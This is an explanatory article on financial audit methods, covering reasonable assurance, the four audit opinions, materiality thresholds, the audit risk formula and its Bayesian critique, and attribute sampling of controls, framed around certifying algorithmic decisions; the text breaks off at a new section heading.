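# Audit sampling and reasonable assurance, and what they offer for certifying algorithmic decisions

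## What an audit opinion claims

In a financial audit, an independent outside accountant examines an organisation's accounts, usually once a year. The audit ends in an audit opinion, the auditor's signed statement on whether the accounts present the organisation's finances fairly in all material respects. A large company's accounts condense millions of transactions, and the auditor examines a small part of them, but the opinion covers the accounts as a whole. Investors and lenders rely on the opinion, which gives them *reasonable assurance*, a high but not absolute level of assurance that the accounts contain no error large enough to matter.

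Auditors have spent more than a century working out how to justify a conclusion about a large set of records after checking only some of them. Benefits agencies, online platforms and banks that let algorithms decide loan applications now have a similar problem, because they make more decisions than anyone could recheck individually, and outsiders may still want to know whether those decisions are broadly right. Whether the auditor's method can help them depends on what an audit opinion commits the auditor to, which is narrower than a newcomer might expect.

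### Standard setters, management and auditors

Two bodies write the auditing rules that matter most here. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) issues the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), which national regulators adopt, sometimes with local additions. The IAASB's *Proposed International Standard on Review Engagements (ISRE) 2410 (Revised)* (2026) describes the board's task as setting high-quality standards and helping national and international rules converge. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of listed companies, subject to approval by the Securities and Exchange Commission. The PCAOB began in 2003 by adopting the existing standards of the American accountants' institute, the AICPA, and has gradually been replacing them. Its current statement of basic principles, *AS 1000*, applies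 to financial years beginning on or after December 15, 2024.

Under both sets of rules, management prepares the accounts and the auditor gives an opinion on them. The PCAOB's *General Responsibilities of the Auditor in Conducting an Audit* (2024), the release that accompanied AS 1000, reports a commenter's warning that some investors may think the auditor drafts the financial statements. In response, the board added "including their preparation" to its description of management's responsibilities.

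Under the IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 200* (ISA 200), an auditor may accept the work only if management acknowledges three duties: to prepare the accounts, to run the internal controls needed to do so, and to give the auditor all relevant information and unrestricted access to staff. The third duty is important because an auditor has no legal power of search and cannot be certain that management has provided complete information.

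### What the report contains and what it leaves out

The PCAOB's *AS 3101* prescribes the American audit report almost sentence by sentence. The first section gives the opinion, the second gives its basis, and the audit firm signs at the end. The second section states that management is responsible for the accounts, that the auditor is independent, and that the auditor planned the work to obtain reasonable assurance. It also lists what the audit included, such as "examining, on a test basis, evidence regarding the amounts and disclosures". The phrase "on a test basis" is the reader's main notice that the auditor did not look at everything. The required text does not include a sample size, an error rate or a level of confidence.

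Most reports on large companies also describe *critical audit matters*, the material points on which the auditor had to make especially difficult judgements. These are not separate opinions, and the PCAOB forbids auditors to use them to weaken the main opinion.

An audit opinion concerns misstatements, which are differences between what the accounts report and what the accounting rules require, whether from error or fraud. A misstatement is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the economic decisions of people using the accounts. Because the opinion covers the accounts as a whole, the IAASB does not hold the auditor responsible for detecting misstatements that are not material at that level. Accounts can therefore contain many wrong entries and still receive a clean opinion, as long as they do not add up to a material amount. The opinion also gives no assurance about any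 particular invoice or customer.

Under ISA 200, the opinion also does not assure the company's future viability or the efficiency of its management. A company close to failure can receive a clean opinion if its accounts present its condition fairly. An American auditor with substantial doubt about the company's survival must add a paragraph about it, but the opinion on the accounts does not change.

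### Absolute, reasonable and limited assurance

Paragraph .14 of the PCAOB's AS 1000 describes reasonable assurance as "not absolute assurance, but a high level of assurance." The auditor reaches it by reducing audit risk to "an appropriately low level" through professional care and sufficient appropriate evidence. Audit risk is the risk that the auditor gives a clean opinion on accounts that are materially misstated. ISA 200 defines reasonable assurance in nearly the same way, with "acceptably low" in place of "appropriately low". Neither definition contains a number. The IAASB treats the assessment of risk as a matter of professional judgement "rather than a matter capable of precise measurement", although auditors may use a formula to plan their work (see the next section).

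Absolute assurance would mean an audit risk of zero. The IAASB explains in ISA 200 why this is not possible, and the Irish regulator's edition, IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 200 (Updated October 2023)* (2023), repeats the explanation. Some figures in the accounts are estimates with a range of defensible values that further testing cannot narrow. People who commit fraud collude and forge documents, which auditors are not trained to authenticate. Users also want the opinion within a reasonable time and at a reasonable cost. For these reasons, most audit evidence is "persuasive rather than conclusive".

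Under the ISAs, the discovery of a material misstatement after a clean opinion does not by itself show that the auditor failed. That depends on whether the procedures and evidence were adequate in the circumstances. American standards used to contain a similar passage and the remark that the auditor "is not an insurer". When the PCAOB proposed to leave this language out of AS 1000, a number of commenters, mostly audit firms, asked for it back. Several feared that investors would come to expect something closer to a guarantee. The board still left it out, and stated that the meaning of reasonable assurance had not changed.

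The firms' reasoning is sound, although they had an obvious interest in the wording. Any method that tolerates some risk of a wrong opinion will produce some wrong opinions, even when auditors apply it perfectly. The public cannot tell from a single failure whether the auditor was careless or unlucky. Someone has to go through the auditor's working papers to find out.

*Limited assurance* is a lower level than reasonable assurance and comes from a review, which is cheaper than an audit. Companies commonly commission reviews of interim figures, such as quarterly results. The reviewer mainly questions the people responsible for the accounts and runs analytical procedures, which check whether the figures make sense against each other and against expectations. The PCAOB's model review report describes a review as "substantially less in scope than an audit" and has the accountant state that no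 opinion is given. The IAASB's *Glossary* (2009) distinguishes the two levels by risk, with the practitioner accepting a greater risk of a wrong conclusion in a limited assurance engagement.

Audits and reviews also word their conclusions differently. An auditor writes that the accounts present the company's position fairly. A reviewer writes that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest that they do not, in the wording quoted by ISCA, the Singaporean accountants' institute. Someone who had barely looked could truthfully write the same sentence, so how far readers can rely on a conclusion worded this way depends on the work behind it. ISCA adds that inquiry and analysis may not be enough for complex entities such as banks and insurers, which may need a full audit.

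### The four opinions

An auditor who has enough evidence and finds no material misstatement gives an *unqualified* opinion, also called a clean or unmodified opinion. Any other opinion is modified. The IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)* bases the type of modified opinion on whether the auditor found a material misstatement or could not get enough evidence to rule one out, and on whether the problem is *pervasive*. A pervasive problem spreads beyond particular items, affects a substantial proportion of the accounts, or concerns a disclosure that readers need to understand them.

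| The auditor's difficulty | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts are misstated | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| Evidence is missing | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

An example report in the PCAOB's *AS 3105* concerns a company that has left certain lease obligations off its balance sheet. The auditor gives a *qualified* opinion, stating that the accounts present the company's position fairly "except for" the effects of the missing leases. The auditor also gives figures for those effects where practicable. The PCAOB does not allow phrases such as "subject to", because it considers them neither clear nor forceful enough.

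In one example, a company carries its property at appraisal values instead of cost and omits deferred taxes, which distorts its inventories, property, liabilities and earnings. The auditor gives an *adverse* opinion, concluding that the accounts do not present the company's position fairly.

A third company did not count its inventory in either of two years and no longer has evidence of what its older property cost. The auditor cannot tell whether the accounts are right, and so issues a *disclaimer*, a statement that the auditor expresses no opinion. The PCAOB does not allow an auditor who believes the accounts are materially wrong to disclaim instead of saying so, or an auditor who disclaims to offer reassurance about selected items. When management significantly restricts the audit, the auditor should ordinarily disclaim, so a company cannot expect to get a clean opinion by withholding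 damaging records.

### Evidence, controls and two ways to be wrong

*Audit evidence* is the information the auditor uses to reach the conclusions behind the opinion. It includes the accounting records and material from other sources, such as a customer's written confirmation of a debt. The IAASB calls the quantity of evidence its sufficiency, and its quality, meaning relevance and reliability, its appropriateness. The auditor needs more evidence when the risk is higher and less when the evidence is better, but more evidence may not make up for poor quality.

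Some of the evidence concerns the company's own controls. A *control* is a manual or automated procedure for preventing or catching errors, such as a rule that a manager must approve each payment. Good controls make misstatements less likely but cannot rule them out, because people make mistakes, collude, and sometimes override the controls they are in charge of. A lapse in a control also does not necessarily cause an error in the accounts. *AS 2315*, the PCAOB's American standard on sampling, gives the example of a payment that shows no sign of the required approval but may still be proper and correctly recorded.

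*Audit sampling* means applying a procedure to only some of the items in a population to draw a conclusion about all of them. It creates *sampling risk*, the risk that the sample leads to a different conclusion from the one the auditor would reach by testing every item the same way. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022), the Irish edition of the international sampling standard, distinguishes samples that make bad accounts look acceptable from samples that make acceptable accounts look bad. Auditors worry mainly about the first error, because it can lead to a wrong opinion. The second usually leads to extra work, because the auditor investigates further and finds that the accounts were right. Larger samples reduce sampling risk, and testing every item removes it.

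*Non-sampling risk* is the risk of a wrong conclusion for any other reason, and a larger sample does nothing about it. The auditor may pick an unsuitable test. In AS 2315 the PCAOB gives the example of an auditor who writes to customers to confirm the debts in the ledger: the replies cannot be relied on to reveal debts that never entered the ledger, however many customers answer. Or the auditor may have the faulty document in hand and fail to recognise the fault. The board considers that good planning and supervision can reduce this risk to a negligible level. That is an optimistic view, since sampling theory provides a way to calculate the first risk and nothing comparable for the second. (An amended version of the paragraph takes effect on December 15, 2026.)

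### Why auditors accept uncertainty

Testing every item removes sampling risk, so an auditor who tests only a sample needs a reason. The PCAOB gives one in paragraph .07 of AS 2315, where it reasons that some uncertainty is already implicit in the idea of "a reasonable basis for an opinion". Whether that uncertainty is justified depends on how the cost and time of examining all the data compare with the harm from wrong decisions based on a sample. If the comparison does not favour sampling, "the only alternative is to examine all of the data", though the PCAOB says this is seldom the case.

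The argument depends on facts that can change, and the board gives no method for measuring either side of it. If software makes it cheap to test every record, or if one wrong decision can do serious harm, the same reasoning counts against sampling. Auditors already apply it this way within a single audit. Under AS 2315, they individually examine any item for which they are unwilling to accept sampling risk, such as a balance so large that an error in it alone could exceed the tolerable amount, and they sample from the rest. Under ISA 200, an auditor may not use expense or difficulty to justify skipping a procedure that has no alternative or settling for evidence that is less than persuasive.

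Auditors came to this position gradually. In the nineteenth century, an auditor in Britain might still check every entry in a small company's books against a receipt or voucher and redo the additions. Railways, banks and industrial companies grew too large for this. In the London and General Bank case of 1895, Lord Justice Lindley, an English appeal judge, described it as ordinary business practice to pick a few cases haphazardly, see that they were right and assume the same of others like them. Such *test checks* became the norm in the early twentieth century. An auditor might go through one month's vouchers, or all the large invoices, and would test less where the company's own internal checks seemed sound. Auditors relied on experience to choose what to test, and nobody could calculate the chance that the untested entries were worse than the tested ones.

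The mathematics of audit sampling came partly from manufacturing, where engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories worked out in the 1920s how to accept or reject a batch of parts from a sample. In 1933 the American accountant Lewis Carman applied probability to audit tests in an article titled "The Efficacy of Tests", but a committee of the AICPA did not accept statistical sampling as a permissible method until 1962. The institute issued a full standard on audit sampling in 1981, from which AS 2315 descends. Statistical sampling in this sense requires random selection and the use of probability theory to evaluate the result. It has never become compulsory, and the PCAOB still lets auditors rely on judgement instead. If they do so properly, their sample will ordinarily be at least as large as an efficient statistical one.

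## How much error and how much doubt are allowed

Before choosing what to test, an auditor decides how large a misstatement must be to matter, and how much risk of missing one that large is acceptable. This threshold, called materiality, is a sum of money. Auditors can express the acceptable risk as a percentage, though no standard requires them to. Together the two decisions largely determine how much work the audit involves.

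### Materiality

Materiality depends on the people who read the accounts. In the United States, the PCAOB's *AS 2105* (2010) takes its test from the Supreme Court, which held that a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably have viewed it as significantly altering the "total mix" of information available. Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), publishes a UK edition of the international standard, ISA 320. *ISA (UK) 320 (Revised June 2016)* (2025) lets the auditor assume that readers know something about business and accounting, study the accounts with reasonable diligence, and understand that auditors work to a materiality threshold. The auditor considers the needs of readers as a group and disregards the effect of an error on any one of them.

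The PCAOB requires the auditor to express materiality as a specified amount, because an auditor can't plan a test around "the total mix". The usual starting point is a percentage of a *benchmark*, a figure in the accounts that readers pay attention to. For a profit-seeking company this is often profit before tax. The FRC's edition gives 5% of pre-tax profit as a possible figure for a manufacturer and 1% of total revenue or expenses for a not-for-profit body, but adds that higher or lower percentages may be appropriate. An auditor may use revenue or gross profit instead if profits are volatile, or a "normalised" profit based on past results if something exceptional happened during the year.

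If a manufacturer has a pre-tax profit of $10 million, an auditor using 5% of profit sets materiality for the accounts as a whole at $500,000. This amount depends on profit and has little to do with how many transactions the company records. If profit fell to $2 million the next year on the same sales, materiality would fall to $100,000, and the auditor would have to search nearly the same ledger for much smaller errors. This is one reason auditors like to normalise profit before applying the percentage.

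### The lower working threshold

An auditor who looked only for single misstatements of $500,000 could miss two of $300,000 in different accounts, which together would be material. The FRC's edition calls this *aggregation risk*, the probability that uncorrected and undetected misstatements add up to more than materiality. To reduce it, auditors plan their tests around a smaller amount, which the PCAOB calls tolerable misstatement and the ISAs call *performance materiality*. The ISAs use "tolerable misstatement" for the amount applied to a particular sample, which may be the same as performance materiality or lower. The manufacturer's auditor sets performance materiality at 75% of materiality, or $375,000, for each account, a reduction auditors call a "haircut".

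The $375,000 limit applies to each account separately, so two accounts that were each wrong by that amount would together exceed the $500,000 materiality threshold by $250,000. The auditor assumes that several accounts are unlikely to contain undetected errors that are all close to the limit and in the same direction. Neither the PCAOB nor the IAASB provides a formula for the haircut. It depends on the auditor's knowledge of the company and on the errors found in earlier audits, so a company with a record of mistakes should get a larger one.

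Auditors also set a *clearly trivial* threshold and do not tally errors below it. Firms commonly cap this threshold at 5% of materiality, which would be $25,000 for the manufacturer.

The Committee of European Auditing Oversight Bodies (CEAOB), which brings together Europe's audit regulators, uses invented figures in *Materiality in the Context of an Audit* (2022) to show how materiality thresholds affect an audit. In one example, an auditor finds a single misstatement of €25 million that management refuses to correct. The company gets a clean opinion if materiality is €30 million and a qualified one if it is €20 million. In another example, cutting the tolerable misstatement from €10 million to €5 million raises the sample from 40 items to 80. A balance of €15 million may go untested if the working threshold is €16.9 million and the auditor sees no particular risk in it. With a higher threshold,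 the auditor therefore tests less and accepts larger uncorrected misstatements.

### When a small error is material

By the late 1990s the 5% convention was so familiar that some companies and auditors treated it as a safe harbour. The staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission objected in *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), or SAB 99, which gives the staff's views and is not a formal rule. SAB 99 describes a company whose misstatements inflate its net income by 4%, and whose management and auditor conclude that the error is immaterial because no item is wrong by more than 5%. The staff reject this reasoning. They accept 5% as a first step, but write that relying exclusively on any numerical threshold "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law".

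What matters besides size is what the error does. SAB 99 lists, among other things, an error that

- turns a loss into a profit, or hides a change in the trend of earnings
- hides a failure to meet analysts' forecasts
- keeps the company within the terms of a loan or a regulation
- increases managers' pay, for instance by triggering a bonus
- conceals an unlawful transaction.

Suppose the manufacturer's true profit was $9.9 million and its chief executive receives a bonus if profit reaches $10 million. A $100,000 error that lifts reported profit to that target is only a fifth of the materiality threshold, but an auditor who found it could well have to treat it as material.

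Companies also cannot always offset one error against another. If a company materially overstates its revenue and overstates its expenses by the same amount, its profit is correct but its accounts are still misleading. The auditor therefore has to consider each misstatement separately before adding them up.

SAB 99 also deals with deliberate errors. A manager who knows that the auditor works to 5% has an incentive to inflate profit by 4.9%. The SEC's staff say that such an intention may be evidence of materiality, since a manager would presumably not bother to manipulate a figure that investors did not care about. Small deliberate misstatements may also break the separate American law on keeping accurate books. In that case the auditor has to make sure that the company's audit committee, the part of the board that oversees the audit, knows about them, unless they are clearly inconsequential.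 Thomson Reuters' *No Need to Change SEC Guidance on Materiality* (2024) reports that experts still approved of the bulletin after 25 years, including its architect, the former SEC chief accountant Lynn Turner.

However, an auditor can apply these qualitative factors only to errors that have already been found. Both the PCAOB and the FRC accept that it is not practical to design procedures to find misstatements that are material purely because of their nature. A search designed to find errors of $375,000 will often miss the $100,000 error that secured a bonus. The auditor must set separate, lower thresholds for accounts where smaller errors would influence readers, such as executive pay or dealings with the directors' other businesses, but this helps only with sensitivities the auditor thinks of in advance.

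### The thresholds auditors actually set

The standards don't set the percentages, so the large firms have written their own guidance. *Materiality Guidance of the Major Public Accounting Firms* (Eilifsen and Messier, 2015) compared the internal manuals of eight of the largest American firms and found their benchmarks, percentages and haircuts highly consistent.

British regulators looked at a similar set of manuals and were less reassured. Inspectors for the FRC's *Audit Quality Thematic Review* (2017) visited eight firms and examined working papers from audits of 32 public interest entities, a class that includes listed companies and banks. The table gives the firms' permitted ranges for such clients and applies them to the manufacturer's profit of $10 million.

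| Firm | Materiality as a share of pre-tax profit | Materiality on a $10 million profit | Working threshold as a share of materiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5–10% | $500,000–$1,000,000 | at most 70% |
| B | 3–5% | $300,000–$500,000 | 40–75% |
| C | 5–8% | $500,000–$800,000 | 50% or 75% |
| D | 3–5% | $300,000–$500,000 | 50–75% |
| E | 5–10% | $500,000–$1,000,000 | 50–80% |
| F | up to 5% | up to $500,000 | 50%, 75% or 90% |
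| G | 3–10% | $300,000–$1,000,000 | 50–75% |
| H | 5–10% | $500,000–$1,000,000 | 40–75% |

An uncorrected error of $700,000 would exceed any threshold that auditors at firms B, D and F could choose, but could fall below the threshold at the other five. The FRC estimated that materiality at four of the firms could be about twice that at the three most cautious ones, and warned that this could affect the auditor's conclusions as well as the amount of testing. These findings are compatible with Eilifsen and Messier's, because manuals can share the same benchmarks and have overlapping ranges, yet still allow one auditor to set a threshold twice as high as another's.

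The FRC found that auditors who used a profit benchmark most often chose 5%. The firm it had identified as the most aggressive in 2013 had since become the most cautious, using less than 5% in about half of those audits.

American auditors do not have to publish their thresholds, so researchers long had to infer them. In *Auditors' Quantitative Materiality Judgments*, Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper (2019) got the real figures for 4,284 annual audits of 2,150 clients from documents that the eight largest firms had given to PCAOB inspectors between 2005 and 2015. The amounts varied substantially around 5% of pre-tax income, and three measures of size (pre-tax income, revenue and assets) together explained about 90% of the variation in dollar materiality. They concluded that auditors weigh several measures and do not mechanically apply a rule of thumb. Very large companies will have far higher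 thresholds than small ones under almost any method, so the 90% figure still leaves plenty of room for two auditors to disagree about the same company.

Choudhary and colleagues then placed each threshold within the normal range for its type of client. Audits with looser thresholds, meaning those near the top of the range, took fewer hours, cost less and produced smaller proposed corrections. In extreme cases, the company was also more likely to restate its accounts later. PCAOB inspectors pick audits that they expect to have problems, so the sample may not represent all audits, although the researchers' checks for selection bias reduced that concern. The study also cannot prove that loose thresholds cause restatements, but its results are what one would expect if auditors who set higher thresholds check less thoroughly and miss more.

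Britain's standard setter was the first to make auditors publish materiality, and the evidence there is similar. For *Audit Materiality and Audit Effort* (2022), Dwyer, Brennan and Kirwan collected the figures by hand from the 2015 audit reports of 328 of the largest companies listed in London. Companies with higher materiality thresholds relative to their assets tended to pay lower audit fees. Fees are an imperfect measure of effort, since they also reflect hourly rates and a premium for risky clients.

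The choice of benchmark can matter more than the percentage. Hallman and colleagues (2022), cited by Dwyer and colleagues, found that 61% of British audits used a benchmark adjusted for items such as restructuring costs, and that the adjustment raised the threshold 88% of the time. Auditors were also more likely to adjust the benchmark when doing so reduced the work required on complex estimates. But Dwyer and colleagues found higher fees where auditors had used adjusted benchmarks, perhaps because a company that is restructuring needs more auditing anyway.

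In a notorious case from 1997, Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the American energy company Enron, based materiality on "normalised" income and arrived at a threshold of $55 million. Enron left $51 million of known errors uncorrected, which was below the threshold but nearly half of the $105 million net income it reported that year. Brody and colleagues (2003), as summarised by Dwyer and colleagues, found that the errors would have been material at either 5% or 10% of that year's income, but not against total assets, revenue or normalised income.

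The FRC spoke to 36 audit committee chairs, and 69% were content with the auditor's materiality threshold and had not challenged it. One committee pressed for a lower threshold and got it, but its audit fee also rose. In principle, materiality reflects how much error readers of the accounts can tolerate, but the auditor sets it without their involvement.

Regulators could narrow the range by prescribing it. After surveying a non-statistical sample of 495 audits in 21 countries, the CEAOB suggested that standard setters publish percentage ranges and set minimum rules for the haircut. Recent British experience suggests that auditors might then be reluctant to use their own judgement. The FRC's *Determining materiality for small and medium-sized entities (SMEs)* (2026) summarises discussions in which practitioners commonly held that the ranges in the 2017 review had become a standard. Many hesitated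 to depart from them even when a small company's owners would tolerate larger errors, and some feared that inspectors would automatically criticise them if they did. (The summary does not represent the FRC's official view.) The review had only recorded what firms did, and no one had shown that its percentages were right. The IAASB will face the same choice between judgement and consistency when it revises ISA 320, work that its *Summary Work Plan 2024–2027* (2026) schedules to start in 2027.

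### The audit risk model

Once the auditor knows what size of error to look for, they must decide how thoroughly to search. The PCAOB's risk standards, published in the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules on Auditing Standards* (2010), split audit risk into the risk that the accounts are materially misstated and the risk that the auditor fails to detect the misstatement. The auditor controls only the second risk, so they must do more or better testing when the company looks riskier.

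An appendix to AS 2315, the PCAOB's sampling standard, turns this idea into a formula that some auditors use for planning:

AR = IR × CR × AP × TD

It applies to one claim about one account, such as the claim that the customer debts in the ledger are real. The terms have the following meanings.

- **AR**, audit risk, is the risk that a misstatement as large as the tolerable amount remains after the auditor has finished.
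- **IR**, inherent risk, is the account's susceptibility to such a misstatement if the company had no controls.
- **CR**, control risk, is the risk that the company's controls fail to prevent or catch it in time.
- **AP** is the risk that the auditor's analytical procedures, and any other relevant tests, fail to catch a misstatement that got past the controls.
- **TD** is the risk that the *test of details*, usually a sample of individual items, fails to catch a misstatement that got past everything else.

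The auditor chooses AR, assesses IR, CR and AP, and solves for TD:

TD = AR / (IR × CR × AP)

Suppose the manufacturer's auditor is checking customer debts and will accept an audit risk of 5%. The auditor does not assume that inherent risk is low, so IR is 100%. The controls seem likely to stop a $375,000 misstatement about half the time, so CR is 50%. Comparing the debts with sales and past payment patterns should catch most of what remains, so AP is 30%. TD is then 0.05 / (1 × 0.5 × 0.3), or about 33%.

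If 1,000 such accounts would each be wrong by $375,000 without controls, the company's controls prevent or correct the error in 500 of them. The analytical procedures catch it in 350 more, which leaves 150. The sample can miss a third of those, or 50, which is 5% of the original 1,000 and the risk the auditor was prepared to accept. The formula allows such a high miss rate for the sample because the auditor also relies on the controls and the analytical procedures.

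The PCAOB tabulates TD for an audit risk of 5% and an inherent risk of 100%. Rounded to the nearest whole percentage, the results are:

| Control risk (CR) | AP = 10% | AP = 30% | AP = 50% | AP = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | – | – | – | 50% |
| 30% | – | 56% | 33% | 17% |
| 50% | – | 33% | 20% | 10% |
| 100% | 50% | 17% | 10% | 5% |

In the bottom right corner, the auditor has no confidence in the controls and no useful analytical procedures, so the auditor relies on the sample alone, and it can miss no more than 5% of bad accounts. In cells higher up or further left, the auditor relies more on other evidence and can use a smaller sample. In the cells with a dash, the other evidence brings the risk down to 5% by itself, and the auditor may not need a sample. No row has a control risk of zero, because the PCAOB assumes that no control is completely effective.

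### Problems with the formula

Three of the four inputs to TD are the auditor's opinions. An auditor can use sampling theory to calculate how many items to examine for a TD of 33%, but has nothing comparable to support the 50% for controls or the 30% for analytical procedures. If the controls at the manufacturer were worthless, the same plan would give an audit risk of 10%. If the analytical procedures were worthless too, the risk would be 33%. Optimistic estimates also reduce the auditor's work, which is a concern because auditors often bid against other firms for the job.

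The PCAOB calls the factors "independent risks", and multiplying them is correct if a misstatement that gets past one check is no more likely than any other to get past the next. Fraud does not meet this condition, because a manager who overrides the controls can also give the auditor a plausible explanation for an unusual ratio and a forged invoice for a sampled transaction.

Suppose 800 of the 1,000 misstatements are honest mistakes and 200 are frauds by management. The controls miss 40% of the mistakes and 90% of the frauds, the analytical procedures miss 20% and 70%, and the sample misses 25% and 67%. Averaged over all 1,000 misstatements, the three rates are 50%, 30% and 33%, as the auditor planned. But all three checks miss 16 of the mistakes and 84 of the frauds, so the true audit risk is 100 in 1,000, or 10%, twice the intended level.

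In principle, the formula can account for this. The PCAOB defines AP and TD as the risk of missing misstatements that have already escaped the earlier checks, so the multiplication is valid whether or not the factors are independent. In the example, 500 misstatements get past the controls and 190 of those get past the analytical procedures, so AP should be 38%, not 30%. But to set AP correctly, an auditor would have to know which kinds of misstatement tend to escape the controls and resist the natural habit of rating each procedure separately.

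The last problem would remain even if every input were exact. AR is a *joint* risk, the chance that the accounts are misstated *and* the auditor passes them. Someone holding a clean opinion wants to know the *conditional* risk, the chance that the accounts are misstated *given that* the auditor passed them. This is always at least as high as the joint risk.

In the manufacturer's case, inherent risk and control risk together imply a 50% chance that the debts are misstated before the auditor starts. The analytical procedures and the sample together miss 10% of misstatements (30% of 33%). Out of 1,000 such accounts, 500 are misstated and 50 of those pass. If all 500 clean accounts also pass, 50 of the 550 passing accounts are misstated. The chance of misstatement after a pass is therefore about 9%, although the audit risk was 5%. It would be higher if the auditor wrongly rejected some clean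 accounts, because fewer clean accounts would then pass.

The gap depends on how likely misstatement was before testing. The next table varies only that likelihood and uses the same tests, which miss 10% of misstatements.

| Chance of misstatement before testing | Misstated and passed (joint risk) | Misstated, given a pass (conditional risk) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5% | 9.1% |
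| 90% | 9% | 47% |
| 100% | 10% | 100% |

The two figures are almost the same for low-risk clients but far apart for high-risk clients, for whom an accurate figure matters most. The PCAOB's own table contains a case like the seemingly absurd one in the bottom row. In the bottom right corner of the PCAOB's table, inherent and control risk are both 100%, which, read literally, means the account is certain to be misstated. A sample that misses 5% of misstated accounts brings audit risk down to 5%, yet every account that passed would be misstated.

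### The Bayesian alternative and the case for the formula

Bayesian statistics treats probability as a degree of belief that changes with evidence, so an auditor can use it to answer the reader's question directly. The auditor starts with a *prior*, the probability of material misstatement before testing, perhaps based on earlier audits and similar companies. Each procedure has two error rates, the chance of passing bad accounts and the chance of rejecting good ones. After each result, the auditor uses these rates and Bayes' rule to update the probability, and keeps testing until it is low enough. If good accounts always pass, the odds of misstatement after a pass are the odds before it multiplied by the share of bad accounts that the test misses. For the manufacturer, even odds times 0.10 gives odds of 1 to 10, which is the 9% probability above.

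Under the Bayesian method, bringing the manufacturer's conditional risk down to 5% would require procedures that together miss no more than 5.3% of misstatements, instead of the 10% the formula allows. With AP still at 30%, TD would have to fall from 33% to about 18%, which means a larger sample. If the prior were 10%, the limits would be nearly the same, at 47% under the Bayesian method and 50% under the formula.

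Bayes' rule does not make the inputs more objective, because the prior is also a judgement. An auditor who wants to do less work can choose a low prior as easily as a low control risk. The method also requires an estimate of how often good accounts fail the audit's tests, which the audit risk formula leaves out. An auditor who records a 50% prior has also put in writing that the client's accounts were as likely as not to be materially wrong, which few auditors would want to explain to the client or a court.

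Defenders of the formula can reply that it was only ever a planning aid. The PCAOB says it expresses general relationships that "some auditors find" useful and does not include every factor that may matter. On this view, auditors set inherent risk at 100% to avoid relying on a lower risk they have not examined, not because they believe misstatement is certain. This makes the plan more cautious. Calculating TD for a misstatement exactly as large as the tolerable amount adds some further caution, since a larger one would usually be easier to find.

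This defence is persuasive as an account of planning. The formula rightly leads auditors to test more where controls are weak and less where other evidence is strong, and a Bayesian plan would adjust testing in the same direction. But if the inputs are conventions rather than beliefs, the resulting 5% is also a convention. The auditor can use it to decide how much to test, but cannot tell a reader that accounts which passed have a 5% chance of being wrong.

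### Whether "reasonable" has a number

AS 2315 does not support reading reasonable assurance as 95% confidence, although 5% appears often in auditors' calculations. The PCAOB says it chose the 5% audit risk in its table "for illustrative purposes". Elsewhere the standard mentions a 5% risk of wrongly accepting an account and a 5% to 10% risk of overrating a control, but only as levels that an auditor who prefers numbers "might" have in mind. It also warns against using risk levels from other fields, because an audit combines many related tests.

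Even an auditor who accepted a 5% risk throughout could not combine those risks into a figure for the opinion, because the formula covers one claim about one account and the opinion covers all the accounts. If an audit involved 20 such claims, each with an independent 5% risk, the chance of at least one undetected misstatement above the tolerable amount would be 64%. The risk of a wrong opinion in a real audit is probably much lower, because most accounts carry less inherent risk than the 100% in the table and because one misstatement of $375,000 would not by its size alone make the manufacturer's accounts materially wrong. Still, the PCAOB gives no rule for combining the risks for each account into a risk for the whole. The calculation also treats non-sampling risk as negligible, so it leaves out errors such as an auditor examining a forged invoice and accepting it as real.

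American law defines "reasonable assurance" in a related context, the duty of listed companies to keep adequate internal accounting controls. According to SAB 99, assurance is reasonable there if it would satisfy "prudent officials" managing their own affairs. A court or regulator can apply this standard of conduct by asking what a careful person would have done, without calculating anything.

The profession has little reason to want reasonable assurance expressed as a number. The Center for Audit Quality (CAQ), which represents American audit firms, objected in its *Comment Letter* (2023) even to the rewording of reasonable assurance in AS 1000. A published percentage would expose the firms much more, because investors could compare it with the share of clean opinions that later proved wrong.

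## Sampling to bound a rate of failure

An auditor who plans to rely on a company's controls has to check that its staff applied them. Suppose the manufacturer from the last section makes 10,000 payments a year, and its rules require a manager to sign a voucher before each one. The rule protects the accounts only if managers followed it throughout the year. Inspecting all 10,000 vouchers would take too long, so the auditor examines a random sample and uses it to put an upper bound on the share that nobody signed.

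This is *attribute sampling*, in which each item either passes or fails. A missing signature on a $50 payment counts the same as one on a $500,000 payment. The method suits manual controls that leave a written trace. Auditors can test automated controls differently, because software applies them the same way each time. If a control leaves no trace, the auditor may have to watch it in operation. The AICPA's *Audit sampling* (1983) gives the example of toll collection on a bridge, where the auditor would sample days and locations and observe the collectors at work. According to the FRC's *Thematic Review Audit Sampling*, most of seven large British firms still based their sampling methods on the AICPA's guide in 2023.

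### Defining a failure

The auditor first defines a *deviation*, a case in which staff did not apply the control as prescribed. If the company's rule is that clerks stamp each paid invoice "Paid", a deviation is a paid invoice without the stamp. The AICPA rejects vaguer definitions, such as a lack of effective cancellation, because they do not describe a departure from the company's own rule. The auditor can ignore parts of a rule that don't matter for the audit. If a purchase order needs four approvals and the auditor is relying on only one, the absence of any of the other three need not count as a deviation.

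The definition also limits what the test can show. A signature on a voucher is evidence that a manager signed it, but the manager may not have read the invoice. To find out whether the approval was sound, the auditor has to repeat the manager's check on the sampled payments, which takes longer.

Next the auditor needs a complete list to sample from. Vouchers in a filing cabinet are a complete list only if nobody has removed any, so it is safer to sample from a payments record that agrees with the bank's. The list must also contain the failures the auditor is looking for. A sample of bills cannot reveal goods that were shipped but never billed, so a test of whether the company bills for everything it ships has to sample from the shipping records.

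The list an auditor samples from should cover the whole year, although auditors often start before the year ends. In one of the AICPA's examples, a company has issued invoices 1 to 10,000 in ten months and the auditor expects about 2,500 more. The auditor draws random numbers between 1 and 12,500, examines the selected invoices that already exist, and examines the rest after they are issued.

### How many deviations are tolerable

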